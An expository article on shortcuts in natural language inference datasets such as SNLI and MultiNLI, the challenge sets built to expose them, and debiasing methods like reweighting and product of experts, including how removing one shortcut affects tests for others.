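# Debiasing natural language inference models: what removing one shortcut does to the others

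## Natural language inference, its known shortcuts and the tests for them

Natural language inference (NLI), also known by the older name recognizing textual entailment, is the task of deciding what one sentence implies about the truth of another. A model reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. Researchers have long treated NLI as a general test of language understanding because doing it properly requires handling negation, quantifiers, tense and word order, as well as a good deal of everyday knowledge.

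If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from it, so the label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true, so it is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because the dogs can't run and sit at once.

Neural models score well on the standard natural language inference datasets, partly because they use shortcuts. A shortcut, which many papers call a bias or an artifact, is a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make it correct. A model that relies on one does well on test data collected the same way as its training data but fails on pairs where the feature points to the wrong label.

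### Two datasets written to order

Most of the work on NLI shortcuts uses two training sets. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced the first, the Stanford corpus (SNLI), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). It has 570,152 sentence pairs. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for three new captions, one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The example of the dogs above comes from their instructions. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers chose a label, and a label stood if at least three of the five people agreed on it. That happened for 98% of these pairs, so the labels are mostly sound.

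Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure on more varied text. Their corpus, MultiNLI (often MNLI), has 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, travel guides, fiction and government reports. The training set of 392,702 pairs covers only five of these genres. The "matched" evaluation set draws on the same five, and the "mismatched" set draws on the other five. Both corpora are still in use, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) evaluates large language models on them.

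Workers on both SNLI and MultiNLI knew the label before they wrote the hypothesis. About 2,500 people wrote SNLI and 387 worked on MultiNLI, an average of more than 200 hypotheses per worker for SNLI and more than 1,100 for MultiNLI. People who have to write that many definitely false sentences will settle into a routine, and a classifier can learn it.

### Where the shortcuts come from

The plainest evidence of shortcuts is that a classifier can often predict the label without seeing the premise. If the hypotheses held no clues, it could do no better than always giving the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time on SNLI and about 35% on MultiNLI. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only which words and word pairs occur, on the hypotheses alone. It reached 67.0%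 on SNLI and 53.9% on matched MultiNLI. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, 2018) got 69.0% and about 55% with a recurrent network. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (*An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, 2020) got a higher score, 60.4% on mismatched MultiNLI, with RoBERTa, a stronger pretrained model.

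Poliak and colleagues ran the same check on ten datasets, and a model that saw only the hypothesis beat the majority-label baseline on six. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two datasets in which people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. That practice can't fully explain the gains, though, because the same model scored 86.6% against a 65.4% baseline on a dataset that a program had assembled from templates.

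The hypothesis-only shortcut consists of the clues behind these scores, most of which are ordinary words. Gururangan and colleagues found that workers wrote entailments by using generic words ("animal", "instrument", "outdoors") and neutral sentences by adding a purpose, a cause or an adjective the premise didn't mention. Workers may have learned this from the instructions, where the sample entailment contains "animals outdoors" and the sample neutral sentence adds "to catch a stick".

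Negation is the easiest way to write a contradiction. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, counted how often each word or phrase occurs with each label. In SNLI, 99.7% of the training hypotheses with "Nobody" are contradictions, and in MultiNLI, 79.0% of those with "never" are. Words with no logical role can also be cues. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, list "sleeping", which signals contradiction 88% of the time in SNLI, presumably because sleep rules out nearly anything else a person or dog in a photo might be doing. Gururangan and colleagues point out that no single word is very common. The shortcut is made up of many small cues, so it is hard to remove by deleting a few of them.

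Length is another clue. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI have a median of 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer, because adding information takes more words than generalizing. Length alone is a weak clue. In the *Empirical Study*, a classifier trained only on the lengths of the two sentences got 41.3% on mismatched MultiNLI, 6.1 points above always predicting the majority label.

A model can use the word-overlap shortcut only if it sees both the premise and the hypothesis. In *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, Zhou and Bansal (2020) trace the shortcut to the habit of reusing the premise's words, which is the quickest way to write a sentence that follows from it. Gururangan and colleagues measured the extreme case, in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. This was true of 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI, against 0.2% of neutral and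 contradictory ones. A model can learn from such data that shared words mean entailment.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, split the idea into three rules, each a special case of the one before:

- **Lexical overlap:** the premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. The rule wrongly takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to entail "The doctor paid the actor".
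- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself. It fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", which contains "the actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. It fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which contains "the artist slept".

Few training pairs in MultiNLI contradict these rules. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs that fit the lexical overlap rule and 261 that break it. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence rule, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent rule. Of the 261 exceptions to the lexical overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, so a model could handle those by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first. All of these pairs together make up well under 1% of the training set, which means that few examples support the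 strict rules, though looser overlap is much more common.

### Tests on which a shortcut fails

A challenge set is a test set on which a particular shortcut gives wrong answers. Researchers have made these sets either by selecting pairs from an existing test set or by creating new ones, and their scores can't all be interpreted the same way.

Gururangan and colleagues made a harder test by selecting pairs from the standard test sets. They ran their hypothesis-only classifier on these sets and labelled the pairs it got right "easy" and the rest "hard". The classifier therefore scores zero on the hard subset, as would any model that used exactly the same cues. The three models they tested scored above zero on the hard subset but below their accuracy on the full test sets. DIIN, the best of the three, scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part.

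They also warned that hard examples may carry artifacts of their own. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, makes "no" a sign that the label is something else. They made this point about filtering training data, but it also applies to the test, since a model that had learned this reversed cue would score higher on the hard subset without using the premise any better.

*HypoNLI* has a stricter version. Liu and colleagues collected patterns of up to three words that predict one label at least 70% of the time in MultiNLI (80% in SNLI), then kept as hard only the test pairs in which every such pattern predicts a wrong label. In one pair, the premise describes a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat. The hypothesis, correctly labelled entailment, mentions a gentleman with "no chest hair" wrangling "his way" through it. "No" predicts contradiction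 and "his way" predicts neutral, so a model that follows the patterns will mislabel the pair. BERT, a network pretrained on a large amount of raw text and then tuned on MultiNLI, scored 75.0% on the hard pairs and 95.2% on the easy ones. Few pairs are left after this filtering. The mismatched MultiNLI version has 371, so each is worth about a quarter of a percentage point.

HANS is the best-known manufactured test, and its scores need the most care to interpret. McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of their three rules, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. They used two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences. For example, "The actor was helped by the judge" suggests that the actor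 did not help the judge, but doesn't rule it out. If a three-label model answers neutral or contradiction, either counts as non-entailment, so chance is 50%.

A model that follows the overlap rule labels every HANS pair as entailment, so it scores 100% on the entailment half, 0% on the non-entailment half, and 50% overall, the same as random guessing. The shortcut causes errors only on the non-entailment half. BERT averaged about 97% on the entailment pairs and 12% on the non-entailment pairs, or roughly 55% overall. That total alone could suggest that BERT was guessing, when it was almost always following the rule. The entailment score is still worth reporting, because a model that always answered non-entailment would score 100% on the other half.

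The test is reasonably fair, since people can answer most of it correctly. On a sample of its examples, three linguists averaged 97% accuracy and crowd workers 76%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate on both labels, which suggests that the overlap rule didn't cause their mistakes.

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, sampled a strong MultiNLI model's errors on the matched set and attributed 29% to word overlap, 13% to negation and 3% to a mismatch in length. They then altered every pair in the MultiNLI development set by adding a statement that is always true, which can't change the label. The word-overlap test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, the negation test adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, and the length test adds "and true is true" five times to the premise. A model that answers contradiction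 whenever it meets "not" would score about a third on the negation test, which is chance with three labels. The model whose errors they had sampled dropped from 74.2% on the original matched pairs to 47.2% on the word-overlap test, 39.5% on the negation test and 48.2% on the length test.

HANS and the word-overlap stress test both target the overlap shortcut, but they detect opposite mistakes. HANS keeps the overlap high and makes the entailment false, so a model that relies on overlap wrongly answers entailment. The stress test lowers the overlap and leaves the entailment true, so models answer neutral more often. For one system, wrong neutral answers rose from 33% of all errors to 85%. The negation test is even harder to interpret. Naik and colleagues expected extra contradiction answers but found extra neutral ones, probably because the added words also reduce the overlap. A low score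 on this test is poor evidence of a negation shortcut unless someone also checks which wrong answers the model gave.

Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, went back to picking existing pairs, this time with a classifier that sees both sentences but not the order of their words. Its features are the content words in the premise, those in the hypothesis, and every pairing of one with the other. The lexically misleading score of a pair is the highest probability that this classifier assigns to any wrong label:

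LMS(x, c*) = max p(c | x) over all labels c ≠ c*

where x is the sentence pair and c* the correct label. They kept pairs scoring 0.7 or more. The classifier is wrong on all of them, so it scores zero. ESIM, a common recurrent model, fell from 76.2% on the matched MultiNLI development set to 48.3% on the misleading subset. With its sense of word order removed it still managed 69.0% on the full set, but only 30.3% on the subset, below the majority label. Because the features include hypothesis words as well as cross-sentence pairs, this subset opposes a mixture of shortcuts and isn't a clean test of any one.

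The table gives the sizes that Liu and colleagues used in the *Empirical Study*, with the score a model would get from the shortcut alone.

| Test | Shortcut opposed | Pairs | Chance | Shortcut alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard subset (SNLI) | Hypothesis-only | about 3,200 | 33% | near 0% |
| *HypoNLI* hard subset (MultiNLI) | Hypothesis-only phrases | about 370 | 33% | near 0% |
| HANS | Word overlap, subsequence, constituent | 30,000 | 50% | 50% (100% and 0% on the halves) |
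| Stress tests | Word overlap, negation, length | about 9,800 each | 33% | about 33% |
| Lexically misleading subset (MultiNLI) | Word cues in both sentences | about 650 | 33% | near 0% |

### One shortcut removed, the others still there

Debiasing is any change to the training or the data meant to reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts. (Social bias is a separate subject.) Researchers usually choose one shortcut, suppress it, and report the model's score on the challenge set built for that shortcut, called the targeted test. Challenge sets for other shortcuts are off-target tests.

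Early results suggested that success on one test might not carry over to another. Nie and colleagues made two sets of sentence pairs in which the words stay the same but the meaning changes. In one set they swapped subject and object, which mostly yields contradictions. In the other they moved an adjective to a different noun, which mostly yields neutral pairs. The ESIM model labeled 2.1% of the first set and 4.8% of the second correctly. After extra training on swapped pairs, it got 99.1% of the swapped pairs right but only 6.5% of the adjective pairs, and the share of adjective pairs it wrongly labeled as contradictions rose from 9.6% to 26.9%. It seems to have learned another shortcut, that the same words in a new order mean contradiction.

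Naik and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. A recurrent network trained on pairs with "and false is not true" added improved from 51.4% to 68.9% on that test, but scored only 49.0% when the added phrase was "green is not red".

Those are closely related, but the shortcuts in MultiNLI are much less so. Hypothesis-only cues appear in one sentence, while overlap is a relation between two. Cross-shortcut transfer is the change that removing one shortcut causes in scores on the tests for the others. It can be positive if a model deprived of an easy cue starts to compare the sentences properly, negative if the model falls back on whichever cue is left, or zero. Measuring it takes care because the tests partly measure the same things and scores vary between training runs.

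## How a model is trained to ignore one named shortcut

Most methods for removing a shortcut begin with a second, weaker model that can use little besides that shortcut. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, worked out nearly the same procedure at the same time:

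1. Choose features that express the shortcut and leave out as much else as possible.
2. Train a bias-only model to predict the label from those features.
3. Freeze it and record b, the probabilities it gives to the three labels, for every training pair.
4. Train the main model on the full sentence pairs, using b to change what it learns from each one.

At test time the main model works alone. The procedure needs no examples from a challenge set, but someone has to know in advance what the shortcut is. (Some later methods drop that requirement.)

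### The bias-only model

For the word-overlap shortcut, Clark and colleagues gave a linear classifier five features of each pair:

- whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise
- whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise
- the percentage of hypothesis words that occur in the premise
- the average distance from a word in one sentence to the closest word in the other, using word vectors that place words of similar meaning near each other
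- the largest of those distances

The classifier's first two features were the subsequence and lexical overlap rules that HANS tests. The classifier had to give neutral and contradiction equal probability, so that it would learn mainly to separate entailment from the other two labels. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2020) added a feature for the constituent rule, which records whether the hypothesis is a subtree of the premise's parse.

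For the hypothesis-only shortcut, researchers usually train a classifier on the hypothesis alone, with the premise hidden. Gururangan and colleagues built a classifier like this to expose a flaw in the data, and researchers now use the same kind as a training tool. The classifier learns which words predict the label, so nobody has to list them.

If a bias-only model solves some pairs by legitimate means, the main model will learn less from those pairs too. He et al. tried a bias-only model that saw all the words of both sentences but not their order, and it reached 66.1% on MultiNLI. When they trained BERT against this model, it lost only 2.4 points of MultiNLI accuracy. Decomposable Attention, an older network that also ignores word order, fell from 72.2% to 56.3%. Their explanation is that a bag of words carries a good deal of real meaning, and a network that can't use word order has little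 else to learn.

### Reweighting and product of experts

Ordinary training minimizes −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the main model gives to the correct label y. Reweighting multiplies this loss by one minus the probability that the bias-only model gives to the same label:

loss = −(1 − b_y) log p_y

Reweighting reduces a sentence pair's weight in training according to how easily the shortcut predicts its label. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use a stronger version, the debiased focal loss, which raises this weight to a power γ. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary reweighting, and their default is γ = 2.

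Product of experts combines the two models' predictions during training and computes the loss on the result:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b), loss = −log p̂_y

This amounts to multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling the products to sum to 1. The loss updates only the main model.

Suppose that every word of a hypothesis also occurs in its premise, and the overlap model gives b = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for entailment, neutral and contradiction. The main model is still undecided, with p = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The products are 0.32, 0.03 and 0.03, which rescale to p̂ = (0.84, 0.08, 0.08). The losses, in natural logarithms, depend on which label is correct:

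| Correct label | Ordinary loss | Weight | Reweighted loss | Product-of-experts loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.92 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Contradiction | 1.20 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 2.54 |

When the shortcut gives the right answer, both methods cut the loss by about four fifths. When it gives the wrong answer, reweighting leaves the loss close to normal, while product of experts more than doubles it. On the contradiction pair, the gradient that lowers the main model's entailment score has a magnitude of 0.40 under ordinary training, 0.36 under reweighting and 0.84 under product of experts.

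The formulas also show where training will end up. Suppose b is accurate, so 80% of such pairs really are entailments, and the main model finds no other way to tell them apart. Ordinary training will teach it to answer entailment with 80% confidence. Under product of experts, the loss is lowest when p̂ is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Since b already supplies that, the main model assigns one third to each label and no longer uses the shortcut. Reweighting turns the proportions 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 into 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, so the main model still prefers entailment, but with only 47% confidence. With γ = 2 the figure drops to about 16%, which means the model treats overlap as evidence against entailment.

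Clark and colleagues used an artificial shortcut to show another weakness of reweighting. They began each MultiNLI hypothesis with a token that stood for one of the three labels and matched the correct one only 3% of the time. The token therefore indicated which label was almost certainly wrong, but not which of the other two was right. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every pair, which made the weights almost equal. On test data with random tokens, reweighting raised accuracy only from 68.1% to 70.4%. Product of experts reached 77.3%, close to the 78.9% of a model trained with random tokens.

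On real data the ranking is less clear. In their experiments, BERT scored 62.4% on HANS without debiasing, 69.2% with reweighting and 67.9% with product of experts, but scores varied a lot between runs. Both methods lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by about a point. Using a hypothesis-only bias model, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy on the hard subset of SNLI from 80.5% to 82.2% with product of experts and to 83.0% with the debiased focal loss. They also showed that the bias-only model doesn't have to be trained first. They trained both models at once and kept the bias-only model's loss from updating the parts of the network that the two models shared.

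All these methods need some pairs that the shortcut doesn't solve. He et al. showed that, in product of experts, the main model learns nothing from a pair if the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 1, because the gradient is zero, and that the pair counts exactly as in ordinary training if the bias-only model gives every label the same probability. If a shortcut predicted every training label perfectly, the main model would therefore learn nothing, and the only remedy would be different data.

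### Lowering confidence instead of weight

Ignoring the easy pairs wastes training data. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) found that most of the accuracy product of experts loses on MultiNLI is lost on pairs that the overlap model can solve. Putting the bias-only model back at test time restored the lost accuracy but also brought back the original poor score on HANS.

Their alternative, confidence regularization, keeps every pair at full weight and changes the answer that the main model should give. They first train a teacher, a model of the same design, in the ordinary way. For each training pair they take the teacher's probabilities t and flatten them according to b_y:

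s_j = t_j^(1 − b_y) / Σ_k t_k^(1 − b_y)

The main model then learns to match s by minimizing the loss −Σ_j s_j log p_j. s approaches one third for each label as b_y nears 1, and the teacher's output as b_y nears 0.

In the example above, suppose the teacher gives 0.95 to the correct label and splits the rest evenly. If that label is entailment, b_y is 0.8 and its target drops to 0.51. If it is contradiction, b_y is 0.1 and its target drops only to 0.93. The main model still learns to label the first pair as entailment, but with less confidence.

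Confidence regularization raised BERT's HANS score from 61.1% to 69.1% and left MultiNLI accuracy unchanged. Product of experts reached 69.2% in the same experiments but lost 1.6 points on the MultiNLI test set. The gain was smaller for the hypothesis-only shortcut. On the hard part of the matched MultiNLI test set, BERT scored 76.8% without debiasing, 78.3% with confidence regularization and 79.8% with product of experts.

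About 3 of the 8 points gained on HANS come from learning from a teacher, rather than from information about the shortcut. When Utama and colleagues trained the main model on the teacher's unflattened output, without a bias-only model, it reached 64.4%.

The correct label affects the target only through b_y. If the teacher followed the shortcut and mislabeled a contradiction, b_y would be small and the teacher's wrong answer would pass to the main model almost unchanged. This is probably uncommon, since the teacher has trained on these same pairs, but the pairs most at risk are those where the shortcut points to the wrong label.

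### Erasing the cue from the sentence vector

Another approach is meant to remove the information the shortcut relies on. It suits networks such as InferSent, which turns the premise and the hypothesis into separate vectors before comparing them. Belinkov and colleagues added a second classifier, the adversary, which predicts the label from the hypothesis vector alone. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary flips the sign of the adversary's training signal before it reaches the encoder. Training therefore improves the adversary's predictions while changing the encoder to make the label harder to predict from the hypothesis vector. At the same time, the ordinary NLI loss trains the encoder to keep whatever helps predict the label when the premise is present.

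Their other version needs no extra classifier. For a fraction of the training pairs, they replace the premise with a random one from another pair, keep the label and reverse the gradient going to the hypothesis encoder. This penalizes the model for predicting the original label from an unrelated premise. One flaw is that a neutral pair often stays neutral with a random premise, so the penalty sometimes falls on a correct answer.

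Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, derive both versions from one idea. A model that had to predict the premise P from the hypothesis H and the label y couldn't succeed by ignoring the premise. By Bayes' rule,

log p(P | H, y) = log p(y | P, H) − log p(y | H) + log p(P | H)

The first term is the ordinary NLI objective, and the second penalizes labels that are predictable from the hypothesis. The last term is treated as a constant, which assumes that premises and hypotheses are independent when the label is unknown. That assumption is doubtful for SNLI, because workers wrote each hypothesis about a particular caption.

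The method works in a toy version of the task. The premise and hypothesis are single letters, and the premise entails the hypothesis if the letters match. In the training data, every entailed hypothesis has a "c" attached. An ordinary model learns to rely on the "c" and scores 50% when the "c" is removed, while an adversarial model with a strong enough penalty scores 100%.

Results on real sentences were disappointing. On the hard subset of SNLI, the targeted test, Belinkov and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 68.0% to 66.3% with the adversary and to 55.6% with random premises. The bias also remained in the encoder, even though the adversary had stopped guessing correctly. When they froze the encoder and trained a new hypothesis-only classifier on its vectors, it did almost as well as one trained without any interference.

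In *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020) trained an encoder against up to 20 adversaries at once. With 2,048-dimensional vectors, a newly trained classifier could still recover the label 66% of the time after ordinary training, 62% after training with one adversary and 53% with 20. A single adversary had a larger effect on smaller vectors, reducing recovery from 65% to 44% with 256 dimensions.

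Those figures are for linear classifiers. After the model was trained against ten linear adversaries, a new linear classifier got 56% from the larger vectors, but a non-linear one got 66%, as much as a linear classifier gets without debiasing. The training seems to have hidden much of the information from linear classifiers without removing it.

Training with 20 adversaries improved accuracy on hard SNLI by 1.6 points, a statistically significant gain. Product of experts is the better choice for the hard subset, where it improved accuracy by 4.2 points over the same baseline, but it lost 3.9 points on the ordinary SNLI test, where the adversaries gained 0.8.

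He et al. say that erasing cues might work poorly for language because the same words carry both the shortcut and the meaning. "Not" may be a shortcut for predicting contradiction, but a model can't do NLI without it. They argue for changing the relation between the word and the label instead, which is what reweighting and product of experts do.

### Changing the data instead

Changing the training data can also break the link between the shortcut feature and a label, with no change to the loss. Researchers either drop pairs that support the shortcut or add pairs that contradict it, so that the feature appears with other labels often enough to stop predicting one of them.

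Dropping pairs is reweighting with every weight set to 0 or 1, and it can easily overcorrect. He et al. removed all the MultiNLI pairs that a classifier using overlap, negation and length features got right, then trained BERT on the rest. Its accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 51.7%. On the lexical overlap part of HANS, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 7.8 to 66.0 for non-entailment and fell from 67.2 to 10.0 for entailment. A model that gives the same answer to every pair scores 66.7 on that answer and zero on the other, so BERT had switched from nearly always answering entailment to nearly always answering non-entailment. The filter had removed the high-overlap entailments, so BERT learned from the remaining pairs to associate high overlap with non-entailment.

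Adding pairs is less drastic, but someone has to produce them with correct labels. Templates like those behind HANS make this easy, and Clark and colleagues concede that training on similar pairs easily solves HANS. They avoided it because they wanted to test whether knowing a general strategy was enough. Pairs made from templates also tend to fix only what the templates cover, as with the model that learned to handle swapped subjects and objects but not moved adjectives.

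More general edits also have problems. In the *Empirical Study*, Liu and colleagues doubled the MultiNLI training set by swapping premise and hypothesis, so that giveaway words would appear in both. Only contradictions are sure to keep their label when reversed, so they used a strong NLI model to label the rest. Annotators who checked a sample of 50 agreed with 84% of the labels. The change didn't help BERT on the hard subset of SNLI, where its score went from 72.2% to 71.7%. Paraphrasing the hypotheses by translating them into German and back gave cleaner labels (93% correct) and a score of 72.1%. Neither edit breaks the link between a giveaway word and its label very directly. For example, a paraphrase of a sentence containing "nobody" will usually still contain a negation.

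### Shortcuts outside the bias-only model's view

In reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularization, information about the shortcut enters the loss only through b. No term in the loss depends on a cue that the bias-only model can't use.

Suppose a contradiction has "never" in its hypothesis and a middling amount of word overlap, so the overlap model gives each label a probability of one third. The product-of-experts loss is then identical to the ordinary loss. Reweighting gives the pair a weight of two thirds, the same as any other pair on which overlap is uninformative, with or without "never". Under both methods, "never" is as useful a clue as it was before. Confidence regularization may even pass this shortcut on directly, because the teacher model learned from the same data and its probabilities reflect every shortcut it picked up.

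The other methods have similar gaps. An adversary that takes the hypothesis vector as input can't detect word overlap, which depends on both the premise and the hypothesis. Adding training pairs weakens only the correlations that those pairs contradict.

Which shortcuts a model learns to ignore depends on the input the bias-only model receives, not on whether anyone has named the exact cue. He et al. showed this by planting a new cue in SNLI. They added the name of a label to the start of each hypothesis, and this label was correct in up to 90% of training pairs but random at test time. Ordinary models lost about 20 points, while models trained against a plain hypothesis-only classifier lost at most 5. That classifier was not designed to detect the cue, but it learned it because its input included the whole hypothesis. A bias-only model limited to the five overlap features would have missed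 the cue.

A cue that the bias-only model does not see can also interfere with removing the shortcut it does see. The probabilistic argument for product of experts assumes that, given the label, the shortcut features are independent of the rest of the pair. Clark and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by adding two tokens to each hypothesis. The token at the start usually indicated the correct label, and the token at the end showed whether the first was reliable. The bias-only model saw only the first token. The main model saw both, and it learned to cancel out the bias-only model's prediction when the end token marked the first as unreliable. On those pairs, it gave the label suggested by the first token a probability of 22.5%, compared with one third for a neutral model, so it had acquired a new bias against that label.

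Their fix, the learned-mixin, lets the main model decide how far to trust b on each pair:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

Here g(x) is a non-negative number that the main model computes from the pair x. In the two-token test, g fell to zero where the first token was unreliable, and accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for product of experts. But on HANS, BERT scored 64.0% with g and 67.9% with product of experts. The main model can also set g to zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. Clark and colleagues added a penalty to discourage this, but they had to choose its strength using the test set.

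A researcher can include several bias-only models in the same loss, but each accounts only for the shortcuts it can learn from its input. The usual evaluation makes the remaining shortcuts easy to miss. Utama and colleagues, for example, tested their overlap-debiased models on HANS but not on the hard subsets, and their hypothesis-debiased models on the hard subsets but not on HANS.

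## What removing one shortcut does on tests for the others

Most debiasing studies up to 2020 ran only the test for the shortcut they targeted. In *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures* (2020), Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues warned that suppressing one shortcut may bias a model in some other direction, and stressed the need to test on more than one challenge set and with more than one base model. The broadest comparison of single-shortcut methods is in the *Empirical Study*, where Liu and colleagues ran the same seven tests on models debiased against three different shortcuts.

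### Three shortcuts and seven tests

They compared an ordinary BERT-base model, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, with six debiased versions of it. Each of the three shortcuts (word overlap, hypothesis-only cues and sentence length) had its own bias-only model, which they used once for reweighting and once for product of experts. For overlap, they used the predictions of the classifier that Clark and colleagues had trained. For hypothesis-only cues, they trained RoBERTa-base on the hypothesis alone. For length, they trained a classifier whose only inputs were the two sentence lengths, their mean and their difference. They ran everything with three random seeds and reported the median.

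Five of the tests are the hard subset of SNLI, the *HypoNLI* hard subset of MultiNLI, HANS, the lexically misleading subset and the length stress test. The other two measure abilities more than reliance on shortcuts. In the lexical inference test, which has about 9,900 pairs, the hypothesis mostly repeats the premise with one word changed, for example to an antonym or a more general term. For the swap test, Liu and colleagues exchanged premise and hypothesis in about 9,800 MultiNLI pairs. A contradiction holds in both directions, so a model should label as contradictions exactly the pairs that were contradictions before the swap.

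The table gives the baseline accuracy and the change in percentage points for each debiased model. RW is reweighting, PoE is product of experts, and the targeted tests are in bold.

| Test | Baseline | Overlap, RW | Overlap, PoE | Hypothesis-only, RW | Hypothesis-only, PoE | Length, RW | Length, PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard SNLI | 72.2 | −1.3 | −0.8 | **+0.4** | **−0.4** | +0.4 | +0.1 |
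| *HypoNLI* | 73.9 | −3.3 | −3.8 | **+0.8** | **−0.9** | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| HANS | 63.8 | **+5.4** | **+7.2** | +1.9 | 0.0 | −6.9 | −4.3 |
| Lexically misleading | 65.4 | −0.6 | −1.2 | +1.7 | +3.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Lexical inference | 85.6 | +1.4 | +2.2 | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Swap | 82.6 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −1.3 | +1.1 |
| Length | 82.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.1 | **+0.4** | **+0.5** |
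| MultiNLI | 83.5 | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.8 | −0.2 | −3.2 | −2.6 |

Removing the overlap shortcut raised accuracy a lot on HANS but lowered it on the hypothesis-only tests. Product of experts raised HANS accuracy from 63.8% to 71.0% and lowered *HypoNLI* accuracy from 73.9% to 70.1%. Reweighting had a similar effect, and both methods also lost accuracy on hard SNLI, so accuracy fell in all four hypothesis-only comparisons. *HypoNLI* is small enough that 3.8 points is only 14 pairs, which makes the shared direction of the four changes better evidence than the size of any one.

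Overlap debiasing also raised scores on the lexical inference test by 1.4 and 2.2 points. The two sentences in each pair share nearly all their words, so a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will miss the contradictions. The test is listed separately from HANS, but it penalizes much the same reliance on shared words.

Debiasing against the hypothesis-only shortcut did no such damage in Liu and colleagues' experiments. HANS scores rose 1.9 points with reweighting and didn't change with product of experts. Scores on the lexically misleading subset rose 1.7 and 3.5 points, respectively, but these gains are only partly off-target because the classifier that selected those pairs used the words of the hypothesis among its features.

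Debiasing improved accuracy on the matching challenge sets for five of Liu and colleagues' six models, although they write in their summary that it did so for each shortcut. The exception was product of experts against the hypothesis-only shortcut, which slightly lowered accuracy on both hypothesis-only tests, from 72.2% to 71.8% on hard SNLI and from 73.9% to 73.0% on *HypoNLI*. Utama and colleagues had gained 3 points on hard MultiNLI pairs with the same method. Some of the difference might be because Liu and colleagues' models never trained on SNLI, but *HypoNLI* comes from MultiNLI itself. Since the product-of-experts model didn't clearly lose the hypothesis-only shortcut, its zero in the HANS column is weak evidence about what losing that shortcut does to HANS accuracy.

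The length results are the strangest. Reweighting against length lowered the HANS score from 63.8% to 56.9%, the largest off-target change in the table, and raised the length test score by 0.4 points. There was little to gain on the length test, since ordinary BERT scored 82.2% on it and 83.5% on unaltered MultiNLI. The length classifier was also barely better than always guessing the most common label. If its probabilities were at all accurate, they were close to one third for every label, which would give nearly every pair the same weight and make the training almost ordinary. Yet the two models trained against length lost the most on MultiNLI, 3.2 and 2.6 points. Something besides the loss of length cues probably contributed to those drops, and it may have lowered the HANS score as well.

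It also isn't clear what kind of mistake the length-debiased models were making. Their score of 56.9% is closer to the 50% that a model would get by always following the overlap rule, so they may have relied on overlap more. But Liu and colleagues report only the total HANS score, which would also fall if the models had become worse at recognizing true entailments.

Across all off-target tests in the table, 20 scores fell, 13 rose and one stayed the same. Only six changes are larger than two points: the two losses on *HypoNLI* after overlap debiasing, the two on HANS after length debiasing, and two gains on tests that also partly oppose the targeted shortcut. The clearest gain on a test for a separate shortcut is the 1.9 points on HANS from hypothesis-only reweighting.

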